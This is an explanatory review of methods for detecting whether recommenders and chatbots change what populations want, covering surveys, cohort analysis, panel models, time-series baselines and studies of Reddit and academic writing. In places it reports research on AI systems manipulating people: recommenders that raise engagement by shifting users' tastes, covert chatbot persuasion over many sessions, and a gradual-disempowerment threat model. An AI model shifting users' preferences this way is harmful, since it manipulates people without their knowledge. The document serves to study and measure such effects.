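# Detecting whether AI systems change what populations want

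## What does it mean for AI to change what a population wants?

Preference drift is a gradual change in what people want, as distinct from a change in what they believe or what they can obtain. If a family switches from beef to chicken only because beef became expensive, its preferences have not drifted. Researchers look for drift linked to two kinds of AI, recommenders and chatbots. A recommender is an algorithm that selects and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees on a service such as Instagram or YouTube. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write a new reply to each user message.

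By influencing what billions of people see and read every day, AI systems may be slowly changing what whole societies value, buy and demand from politics. A population-level change like this is a shift in the distribution of preferences across a society, and the shift in any one person may be too small for that person to notice. It is hard to detect, partly because wants change all the time for other reasons and partly because these systems are so widespread that few unexposed people are left for comparison.

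### Two kinds of exposure

Recommenders infer what users like mostly from what they click, watch or buy, and pick the next items accordingly. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can become a loop, since behaviour often comes before a preference and helps to create it. For example, someone who watches enough cycling videos may end up wanting a bicycle. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes another mechanism. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period can raise its score by finding what a user likes, but also by moving the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody at the company intends this. The paper's experiments used simulated users, so they give a reason to look for this mechanism but don't establish how often it operates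 on real people.

Chatbots add conversation and memory. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the term "longitudinal effects" for impacts that grow, or only appear, as a person keeps using a system. They argue that persuasion spread thinly over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one. Exposure is also harder to record, because a chatbot may give a particular reply only once, to one person, while thousands of people may see the same post in their feeds. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out that researchers cannot now find out how a model would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then.

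Both kinds of system reach very large numbers of people. Meta's apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The number who scroll through a ranked feed each day is presumably lower, because the total includes the messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger as well as Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. This is the company's own count, and it may include some people more than once. According to a footnote in a 2025 usage study, reported in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, logged-in users were counted by account and everyone else by browser cookie. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue,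 falling net income* (2026), but *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives this as a monthly figure, so it is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly total.

The number of people who use AI for news or politics is a poor guide to how much exposure each of them gets. Metaxa and Engler cite an estimate that language models take up 2.9 percent of all time spent online. They also cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally, and 39 percent had used it to understand politics at least rarely, which is a low bar. Many people now have some political exposure to chatbots, but for most of them it is probably still slight.

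### Wanting, believing and doing

A tenant lives in a city that is debating stricter rent control. She wants it, believes it would hold down rents without shrinking the supply of flats, and votes for a candidate who promises it. Her want is a preference, her view of its effects is a belief, and her vote is behaviour.

The three can differ. She may want rent control but vote for someone else because of the schools. Or she may read that rent control reduces building, conclude that it does not work, and stop supporting it, although her underlying want, an affordable flat in her own neighbourhood, has not changed. This second case makes drift harder to detect, because her answer to "Do you support stricter rent control?" changes exactly as it would if her wants had changed.

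That answer expresses an attitude, meaning a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. Attitudes usually mix wants and beliefs. Franklin and colleagues draw the underlying distinction between mental states about how the world ought to be and those about how it is. They define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. They also note that psychologists separate a desire, which has a single object, from a preference, which compares alternatives. The comparison matters in politics because nearly everyone desires both low rents and plentiful housing, but people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

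Researchers can measure beliefs fairly easily by asking factual questions or by asking people to forecast what rents would do under the policy. They measure behaviour using voting records, platform logs or people's own reports. Preferences are difficult to measure, and there are three common methods.

The cheapest way to measure what people want is to ask them. Researchers can compare answers across decades if the wording stays the same, and Mitchell and colleagues list established questionnaires on basic values, such as openness to change, that researchers could use to track chatbot users over time. But people do not always answer honestly, and the phrasing of a question can change their answers.

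In a forced trade-off, respondents choose between packages. One might cap yearly rent increases at 2 percent but lead to 5,000 fewer new flats, while the other has no cap and the 5,000 flats are built. Because the question specifies the consequences, a tenant's beliefs about how housing markets work affect her choice less, so her answer is closer to a pure preference. The weakness is that her answer has no real consequences for her.

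The third way puts money at stake. Researchers might give each participant 20 dollars and let them keep it or give some of it to a tenants' association, so that an insincere answer costs them money. But the sums are small, and the choice also depends on a participant's income and on whether she thinks the association is any good.

Economists use the term revealed preference for preferences inferred from what people do. Platforms make such inferences on a vast scale. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that limits this approach. Without further assumptions about what counts as acting well, observed choices cannot determine both a person's preferences and how rational that person is. A man who scrolls until two in the morning may love the feed or may be failing to stop, and his log looks the same either way.

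Most studies of feeds and chatbots measure attitudes, typically with survey questions about parties, politicians and policies, and use them as a proxy for preferences. This proxy is useful, but when a chatbot has mainly supplied facts or falsehoods, attitudes can change a lot while the underlying wants stay the same. Surveys can also miss changes in wants on matters that no questionnaire covers.

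### Three claims in one

The statement "AI changed what people want" combines three claims, each of which needs its own proof. Suppose support for stricter rent control in a city rose from 48 to 55 percent over five years, while chatbots came into general use.

First, the distribution must have moved. If pollsters survey 1,000 randomly chosen people at the start and again at the end, the margin of error on the difference is a little over four percentage points, so chance would rarely produce a seven-point gap. The pollsters must also have asked the same question and sampled the same kind of population both times. Even a real shift does not show that anyone changed their mind, because the average also moves when older generations die and younger ones with different views replace them (cohort replacement).

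Support must also have moved by more than it would have anyway. If it had been climbing by one point a year since long before chatbots, that trend would account for five of the seven points. The remaining two are well inside the polls' margin of error. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the baseline, the estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A different guess about the earlier trend could double the excess or eliminate it.

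Finally, AI has to be the cause of the excess. A tenants' campaign or a wave of evictions in the same five years could explain it equally well. Comparing heavy chatbot users with non-users does not establish that AI is the cause, because the heavy users may be younger and more likely to rent, and so favour rent control more anyway.

AI can have an effect even when the average doesn't change, which complicates the first claim. If support had been about to fall to 40 percent, a recommender that kept it at 48 would have changed what the city wanted, but the chart would show a flat line. A feed could also make tenants keener and landlords more hostile without changing the average. So researchers want to measure the gap between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the exposure, and movement over time is only a clue to that gap.

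### Reading an experiment

Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, but random assignment is the standard way to approximate one. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and toss a coin for each to decide whether that person uses a chatbot for political questions for a month or joins a control group that does without. The result of the toss doesn't depend on age, income or politics, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. If rents jump during the month, they jump for both groups, and the effect of the jump cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

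Say the participants then rate rent control from 0 to 10, and the chatbot group averages 5.25 against 5.00 in the control group. To judge the size of this difference, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. If the SD is 2.5 points, the effect is 0.1 SD. Expressing effects this way lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. An effect of 0.1 SD is negligible for one person, but across a population whose opinions follow a bell curve, it would turn an even split into roughly 54 to 46.

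The estimate of 0.25 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.47. Loosely, this is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. More strictly, if the researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero means the study hasn't shown an effect, but it doesn't mean there is none. If the interval is wide, it may still include effects large enough to swing an election.

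Some participants also ignore instructions. Perhaps only 600 of the 1,000 people in the chatbot group ever open the chatbot. The researchers still compare the full groups as the coin flips assigned them, and the difference is called the intention-to-treat effect. Dropping the other 400 would make the groups less comparable, because people who follow instructions differ from people who do not. Keeping them dilutes the measured effect, because it averages in people who never used the chatbot. If the invitation alone changed nobody's views, and nobody in the control group used a chatbot for politics, the effect on the 600 who complied was the full-group difference of 0.25 divided by 0.6, or about 0.42 points.

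An experiment of this kind provides evidence on the third claim, about cause, but only for the people who took part and the time it lasted. Mitchell and colleagues also note that participants drop out of long trials, that volunteers are not typical users, and that people may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

### Why detection matters, and what it leaves open

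Research on the long-term risks of AI gives one reason to care about drift. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by machines. On this account, economies, cultures and states serve human wants tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems must keep people reasonably content because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and thought, these systems need people less, and people therefore lose much of their ability to steer them.

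Culture is especially important to the argument because it shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that giving citizens more power over the state may keep it responsive, but also leaves it more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. It follows that votes and purchases correct a harmful change only while people still want it corrected. If their preferences have shifted along with the harm, democratic institutions can work as designed without correcting it. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to detect disempowerment, but concede that many social systems have no outside reference point to measure against. The problem is worse for preferences, since what people want is the standard for judging whether an economy or a government still serves them.

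*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two versions of this scenario, including Kulveit's, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress alongside a gradual loss of human power. But the case for measuring drift does not depend on the catastrophe happening. A shift of a few points in what voters want from housing policy would matter to a city even if humanity's future were secure.

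Drift is not bad in itself, either. Preferences change through schooling, friendship, parenthood and age. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They also give weight to what they call meta-preferences, which are people's wishes about their own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy exercise more or to be rid of a prejudice. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against designing recommenders that never influence preferences, because users often consent to the influence. The tenant who comes to want rent control after a year of posts about evictions may be glad she saw them, or angry to learn why the platform kept choosing them for her, but her score on the 0-to-10 scale would be the same either way.

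## How can surveys tell changed minds from a changed population?

A shift between two polls can come from changed minds, cohort replacement, or both. To tell these apart, researchers need to question the same people again, or at least know when their respondents were born.

### Two ways to repeat a survey

In a repeated cross-section, pollsters put the same questions to a new random sample each time. Every sample includes people who have recently come of age or arrived from abroad, so the series tracks the whole population as its membership changes. But it can't show how individuals' opinions change. If support for a policy stays at 50 percent, nobody may have changed their mind, or 10 percent of adults may have started supporting it while another 10 percent stopped.

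A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, would reveal those switches and show the order of events, such as whether someone's view shifted before or after she started using a chatbot. But a panel ages with its members. Someone who was 12 when researchers recruited an adult panel is not in it, so the researchers cannot measure cohort replacement unless they keep adding new members.

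American support for same-sex marriage rose too fast for generational replacement to be the only cause, but the other causes were hard to identify from cross-sectional surveys. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) therefore used a panel survey that ran from 2008 to 2016 to test three possible explanations.

### Splitting a shift in two

Suppose support for free public transport rises from 50 to 56 percent over ten years. Eighty percent of adults are present at both dates, and their support rises from 52 to 54 percent. The other 20 percent at the start die or emigrate before the second survey, and 42 percent of them supported the policy. The 20 percent who replace them are mostly young people who have turned 18, and 64 percent of this group support it.

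Changed minds contribute 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, and replacement contributes 0.2 × (64 − 42) = 4.4 points. Almost three quarters of the six-point rise would have happened even if support among the people present throughout had not changed. The 1.6 points are a net figure, so many more people may have changed their minds, with switches in opposite directions cancelling out.

This calculation requires knowing who stayed and who left, which cross-sections don't record. But they usually record year of birth, which never changes, so researchers can compare people born in the 1970s in one survey with different people born in the 1970s in the next.

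The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh built a standard method on this idea in 1989. It uses a regression, a formula that estimates how support varies with both survey year and birth year. In the transport example, support might rise by 0.2 points per calendar year within each generation and, within any one survey, be 0.4 points higher for each later year of birth. Over ten years, change within generations then contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If the average age of adults stays the same, their average birth year also moves forward by ten years, so replacement contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. The split differs a little from 1.6 and 4.4 because the regression applies the yearly trend to the whole population, including newcomers.

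*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied Firebaugh's method to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The share who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was not wrong at all rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. Change within generations accounted for 27.2 points of the rise, and the replacement of older generations by younger ones accounted for 17.4. These add up to slightly less than the full rise because the method fits straight lines to a curved trend.

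The results are quite different for shorter periods. Between 1973 and 1991, acceptance hardly moved because replacement added 4.8 points while change within generations subtracted 4.6. Between 2002 and 2018, both raised acceptance, change within generations by 21.0 points and replacement by 8.2. So when a national average stays flat after a new technology arrives, replacement and change within generations may be offsetting each other.

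### The age-period-cohort problem

The split shows where a shift took place but not why. Researchers distinguish three kinds of cause. An age effect comes from getting older, which may lead people to buy a car and lose interest in buses. A period effect comes from events that reach everyone at about the same time, such as a fuel shortage or the arrival of chatbots. A cohort effect is the lasting influence of growing up at a particular time.

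Data alone cannot separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, because age equals the survey year minus the birth year. Anyone who is 30 in 2026, for example, was born in 1996 or late 1995. Researchers can therefore never vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed.

In the transport example, at least three accounts fit the surveys equally well. The effects are in percentage points of support.

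| Account | Each year of ageing | Each calendar year | Each later birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing has no effect | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Generations do not differ | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| The times have no effect | +0.2 | 0 | +0.6 |

In every row, a generation's support rises by 0.2 points a year, people born a year later are 0.4 points more supportive in any one survey, and the national average rises by six points in ten years. But an effect of AI on all adults at once would be part of the calendar-year column, and that column differs between rows. Over the decade it amounts to two points if ageing has no effect and six if generations do not differ, and it could also be zero.

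Fosse and Winship (2019) show in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that, for any set of slopes that fits the data, adding the same number to the age and birth-year slopes and subtracting it from the calendar-year slope leaves the predictions unchanged. A larger sample doesn't help, and neither does following the same people in a panel, because they still age one year with each calendar year.

Surveys can't separate the straight-line parts of the effects of age, survey year and generation, but they can identify bends and jumps if the three effects simply add up. For example, *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* found small differences between American generations but larger ones between survey years. Attitudes became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, and then more conservative again before drifting back. A sudden change in 2023,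 or a trend that clearly steepened once chatbots arrived, would show up in the same way. A steady drift over the two decades in which recommenders spread would be much harder to assign to one of the three effects, and preference drift might well look like that.

Telling changed minds from a changed population requires assumptions. Firebaugh's regression leaves out age, which amounts to assuming that ageing has no effect. Fosse and Winship argue that this assumption is usually too strong. Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge that their estimate of change from population replacement mixes cohort and age effects, and that their estimate of change within generations mixes period and age effects.

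Weaker assumptions produce a range instead of a single number. Suppose researchers assume only that ageing never makes people keener on free transport and that later generations are no less keen than earlier ones. The calendar-year effect must then lie between 0.2 and 0.6 points a year, or two to six points over the decade. The range is wide, but it excludes zero. Fosse and Winship report that such bounds can be very narrow. In a study of American homicide rates, they assumed that the effect of age rose during adolescence and fell after young adulthood, and that the period effect did not decline during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s. These assumptions narrowed the range almost to a single value.

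Researchers can also replace the calendar year with a measured cause, as one study of women's employment did with the unemployment rate. For AI, the obvious candidate is the share of people who use it. This works only if AI use captures everything about the period that affected the attitude, which is hard to believe when there were also inflation and wars. And if AI use rises by the same amount each year, the original problem returns.

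The demographer Norman Ryder, whose 1965 essay shaped the field, wanted to stop trying to separate the contributions of age, period and cohort. *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023) quotes him calling this "a question without an answer". He preferred to describe how each generation's views develop and how successive generations differ. Such descriptions are enough to show that preferences changed, but showing that AI changed them requires more evidence.

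### Do adults change their minds for good?

A panel survey can show whether a change lasts. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how adults answer the same question over the years. In the active updating model, new experiences move people to a new position, and the next change starts from there. In the settled dispositions model, people form a tendency early in life, and their answers may shift after a news story or a bad day but then return to it.

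Three interviews are enough to compare the models. If changes last, a person's third answer should resemble her second more than her first. If she is wandering around a fixed point, the first two answers should be equally good guides to the third. Kiley and Vaisey put this into an equation:

predicted third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

β measures how predictable people are overall, and φ measures how much more predictive the second answer is than the first. A φ of 0.5 suggests settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 suggest lasting change.

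They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey's panels of 2006 to 2014, which interviewed people three times over four years. One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all those changes had been passing moods or mistakes, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The excess of 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, is the evidence of lasting change. It is not much above the noise, since chance would typically move the count by about eight in either direction.

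That question showed more updating than most. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, about 40 percent. On most questions, fewer than 1 percent of people appeared to change their answers lastingly over two years, and the figure was never above 5 percent. On some subjects, including general political outlook and whether most people can be trusted, all the evidence of updating came from respondents aged 30 or younger.

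All six questions on gay rights were exceptions, showing lasting change among adults. This fits the large within-generation shift that Kranjac and Wagmiller found. Support for legal marijuana also rose in those years, but apparently more through generational replacement. Gay rights were much in the news at the time and leading politicians were changing their positions, so adults may revise their views mainly when an issue is prominent.

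Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a different statistical method and treated each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71 percent of them and a model of active updating in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three panels for only three questions, all about habits or possessions: reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars.

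Other researchers see more change in individuals. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, cite work by Lersch showing that adults do change, but only a little compared with the lasting differences between people. Their own study covered 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Opinions on subjects that people find hard to discuss changed more through cohort replacement, while opinions on easier subjects changed more within generations. One explanation they offer is that people rarely hear what others think about sensitive subjects, so they have little reason to reconsider their own views. A chatbot that people consult in private might make them more likely to reconsider, though this is only a guess.

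These results make large, lasting effects of AI on adults look less likely, but φ in Kiley and Vaisey's equation can't reveal a shift that everyone shares. A nudge that moved every respondent by the same amount would change only the equation's constant. A chatbot that leaned slightly in one direction with all its users could have roughly this effect. Vaisey and Kiley's later method does allow for changes in the average, and a model with no such change and no lasting individual change fitted 83 percent of the 536 sets acceptably, so shared shifts were probably small on most questions. But an acceptable fit may not rule out a shift of a point or two, and the panels ended eight years before ChatGPT came out.

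### A generation that grows up with AI

Researchers usually treat cohort replacement as a rival explanation and subtract it before looking for an effect of AI. This made sense when everyone entering adulthood had grown up without AI, but it makes less sense for people who used recommenders and chatbots throughout their teens. If views settle early, as the panel evidence suggests, AI may have its largest influence on people too young for adult surveys. They would then enter the adult population with views AI had already influenced, and that effect would appear in the data as cohort replacement.

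In the transport example, newcomers stood at 64 percent. Suppose they would have stood at 58 percent had they grown up without AI. Then AI produced 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 of the 4.4 points of change from replacement, and a researcher who subtracted all 4.4 as background would miss that effect. Attributing all 4.4 points to AI would also be wrong, because young adults differed from their grandparents long before recommenders existed. The estimate depends on the 58 percent figure, which researchers can't observe and would have to project from earlier generations.

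If AI mainly affects people who grow up with it, the national average will change slowly. If 2 percent of adults are replaced each year, a six-point shift among newcomers moves the average by only 0.12 points a year. Surveys of teenagers could detect the effect much earlier. Comparing today's 17-year-olds with those of 2015 removes the effect of age, but it doesn't separate the effect of growing up with AI from everything else that changed in between. A panel that starts in childhood and records each child's use of AI would come closer, because it could compare children of the same age in the same year who use AI to different degrees.

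### Linking AI use to changed views

Suppose a panel finds that people who use chatbots heavily are more in favour of free public transport. Chatbot use may have changed their views. It may also be reverse causation, where the attitude came first and people who had become interested in transport policy turned to chatbots to read about it. Or something else, such as moving to a large city, may have caused both.

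A cross-lagged model uses each person's attitude and AI use at the first interview to predict both at the second. If earlier AI use predicts later attitudes, but earlier attitudes don't predict later AI use, reverse causation becomes less plausible. But the basic model still compares different people with one another. City dwellers may use more AI and also be growing more supportive of free transport for unrelated reasons, and the model would count that change as an effect of AI.

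A fixed-effects model compares each person with herself at other times. It estimates whether her support is higher in the years when she uses AI more, after allowing for the average change across the whole panel. Anything about her that stays constant, such as her upbringing or year of birth, cancels out. Other things that change along with her AI use can still distort the estimate. For example, a new job might bring both a chatbot and left-wing colleagues. Fixed effects also don't show whether AI use changes support or support changes AI use, unless researchers use the timing of the changes.

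Allowing for the average change can remove part of AI's effect from the estimate. Suppose support rises by three points among people who take up a chatbot and by two points among everyone else. The model's estimate of AI's effect is one point. But if the non-users moved partly because they talked to users, or read articles that AI helped to write, then AI also caused some of the two-point rise that the model subtracted.

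Dropout can also hide change. Suppose 100 people in a panel of 1,000 change their views lastingly. If half of those 100 leave the panel, but only a quarter of the other 900 do, 50 of the remaining 725 people are changers, so lasting change appears to affect 6.9 percent instead of 10. Researchers give more weight to the remaining members of groups that tend to leave, such as the young, but this corrects only for traits they have measured. Vaisey and Kiley note that if some unmeasured factor makes people more likely both to drop out and to change lastingly, their results would understate the change.

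Taking part in a panel can also affect people's answers, which researchers call panel conditioning. Kiley and Vaisey describe two versions. Repeated questions may lead people to think an issue through and settle on a view, which is a real change that would not have occurred otherwise. People may also repeat their earlier answers to appear consistent, which conceals change. In a panel on AI, asking people every few months whether they discuss politics with a chatbot may also prompt them to start. Researchers can check for conditioning by putting the same questions to a fresh sample at each wave, provided they can also screen out answers written by AI.

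Few published panels seem to link measured AI use to political or moral attitudes. The long-run trials that Mitchell and colleagues describe last three to twelve weeks and mostly measure outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence on the chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) did track support for a universal basic income, but in a randomised experiment rather than a panel of ordinary users.

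Surveys of what people think about AI are easier to find than surveys of whether AI changes what they want. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023, apparently with a new sample each time. The share of answers rejecting AI in decisions as "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent. Only a few percent of adults enter or leave a population in 17 months, so turnover can't explain much of this rise. If 3 percent of adults were replaced by people whose share of such answers was 30 points higher, the overall share would rise by less than one point. So, unless the two samples differed in some way that the quotas for age, gender and language missed, many people probably changed their minds. They may have done so because they used ChatGPT or because they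 read about it, and we can't tell which from these surveys.

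## What would people have wanted without AI?

A good survey can measure what people want now and what they wanted before, but not what they would want today if recommenders and chatbots had never existed. Researchers have three main ways to estimate that baseline, and each depends on an assumption they can only partly check.

### Three kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is the population's own past, as in the rent control example, where the earlier trend accounted for five of the seven points. This baseline assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without AI, which would be wrong if something else changed the trend at about the time AI arrived.

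Another option is to compare how much the views of heavy and light AI users changed over the same years, a design known as difference-in-differences. The two groups may start at different levels, but the comparison assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without AI. It also assumes that AI has not affected light users' views, even indirectly.

Researchers can also compare an outcome that AI may affect with one that it should not. Suppose chatbots often recommend free public transport but rarely mention Sunday shopping. If support for both rises equally, the cause is probably something general, such as a change in who answers the survey. This method assumes that everything except AI affects both outcomes equally. Suitable pairs are hard to find in politics, because people who change their minds on one issue often change them on related issues too.

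### Projecting a trend forward

The standard way to project a population's past is an interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, set out the method for events that reach a whole population at a known time. In its corrected form, the equation is:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the outcome, T is the time since the series began, and T₀ is the time of the event. X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the slope before the event, β₂ is the jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. Setting β₂ and β₃ to zero gives the baseline.

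Suppose support for free public transport starts at 40 percent and rises by 0.1 points a month. A chatbot comes out in month 60, and support jumps by one point and then rises by 0.15 points a month. In month 84 the baseline is 40 + 0.1 × 84 = 48.4 percent. Actual support is 48.4 + 1 + 0.05 × 24 = 50.6 percent, so the estimated effect is 2.2 points.

The tutorial's original equation used T instead of T − T₀, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) warned in a corrigendum that this could mislead readers about the coefficients. In the transport example, the original equation would give the same total effect, but β₂ would be −2 instead of +1, so a careless reader would report a sudden fall.

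The tutorial's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, were then about 11 percent lower than projected. The ban suited the method because it started everywhere on one day and because the acute effects of smoke on the heart fade quickly. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that lung cancer would have been a poorer outcome to study, because it develops after a long delay that varies from person to person. Preference drift probably has a similar delay, which would make it less suited to this method.

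Seasons can produce a false effect. If people like free buses more in winter, and winter months make up a larger share of the data after the chatbot's launch than before it, the model's estimate of the chatbot's effect will include the effect of the weather. Researchers can correct for this by adding a term for each calendar month to the model.

That correction doesn't work for elections, which don't happen every year. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, three weeks after the American midterm elections, so any series on American politics would probably have shifted that winter even without ChatGPT.

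Few people used ChatGPT on its first day, so its effect would appear as a gradual change in the trend's slope, which could have many other causes. Researchers who look at the data first and then choose the best-fitting start date and shape can easily mistake chance for an effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance whether to expect a jump, a change in slope or a delay.

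Researchers can check a projection with a placebo date. They repeat the analysis as if the launch had happened earlier, at a time when it couldn't have had any effect, and the estimated effect should be close to zero. They can also keep the real date and use a placebo outcome, which is one that AI should not change. The estimate should again be close to zero.

### A political forum before and after ChatGPT

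*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline of this kind to study r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. The researchers collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors. To account for seasonal changes, they compared the change after 30 November 2022 with the change after the same date in 2021.

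They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. They then labelled each commenter by the average score of their comments from June to December 2021.

By this measure, liberal authors became more liberal after ChatGPT's release and conservative authors more conservative, relative to the year before. The shift is less than 0.1 SD. Wang and colleagues call it substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side, but most comments score at or near zero, so even a small shift can do this. The measure is also weak. It correlates positively with seven machine-learning measures of political slant, but none of them explains more than 0.1 percent of its variation.

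The baseline is a bigger problem. The table shows the change in the average score after 30 November in each year, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Authors | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

The two groups barely moved when ChatGPT came out. Wang and colleagues estimate a polarising effect only because they compare this with the previous year, when both groups moved towards the centre. The estimate is an effect of ChatGPT only if both groups would have moved towards the centre again without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a deviation from the earlier pattern and not an absolute divergence.

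The movement in 2021–22 may come from the way Wang and colleagues labelled authors. Someone who happened to write about gun violence several times in October 2021 would count as liberal. After the labelling period ended on 1 December, that person's average would tend to drift back towards zero even if their politics stayed the same. This regression to the mean would distort 2021–22 but not 2022–23, and it would be strongest for people who comment rarely, since a few phrases decide their label. The estimated effect is almost four times as large among less active authors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, partly because these authors' comments became longer relative to the year before. But comment length hardly changed in 2022–23, so that difference also comes mostly from 2021–22.

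The placebo dates also raise doubts. A placebo date should give an estimate near zero, but when Wang and colleagues moved the launch date six months or a year earlier, they found effects about as large as the main one, in the opposite direction. This shows that the method can produce effects of this size without ChatGPT, although they take it as evidence that Reddit was not already polarising.

The study also found that comments became less hostile and less toxic. The fall in hostility is more convincing because it took place in 2022–23 itself, while hostility was flat in the comparison year. But the fall is only about 0.03 SD, and the fall in toxicity is smaller and statistically weak. The end of the midterm campaign could also have calmed the forum, and there was no such campaign in 2021.

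Even if all these estimates were right, they would describe changes in text, not necessarily in what people want. Wang and colleagues note that liberal authors posting more liberal comments doesn't mean that they became more liberal. They suggest that people used ChatGPT to write replies and that it tended to echo the post they were answering. They also found less hostility in comments that a detection program classed as human, which might mean that people had adapted to a politer forum. But the program can't reliably distinguish human comments from AI-written ones. It gave the median comment only a 16.5 percent chance of being human, even though three of the study's four periods came before ChatGPT existed.

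### Counting surplus words

Projection has worked much better for vocabulary. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea of excess deaths, which epidemiologists used during the Covid pandemic to compare actual deaths with the number they would have expected. For each word in 14 million biomedical abstracts, they projected the share of abstracts that would contain it in 2024:

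expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word was becoming rarer, its expected share for 2024 was its 2022 share. A word that rose from 10 percent of abstracts in 2021 to 11 percent in 2022 would have an expected share of 13 percent in 2024. If its actual share were 17 percent, the excess would be four percentage points. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected.

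They repeated the calculation for every year from 2013. The surplus words in earlier years were mostly about new subjects, such as "Zika" in 2017 and "lockdown" during the pandemic. In 2024 they were almost all style words, which no event in medicine would explain. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), concludes that authors used AI on at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts.

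This is a minimum because many abstracts that went through a chatbot contain none of the telltale words. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) refined the method, applied it to full papers, and estimated that 89 percent showed signs of AI use by December 2025. They also warn that the projection becomes less reliable with time, because people may start to copy or avoid words that AI uses often.

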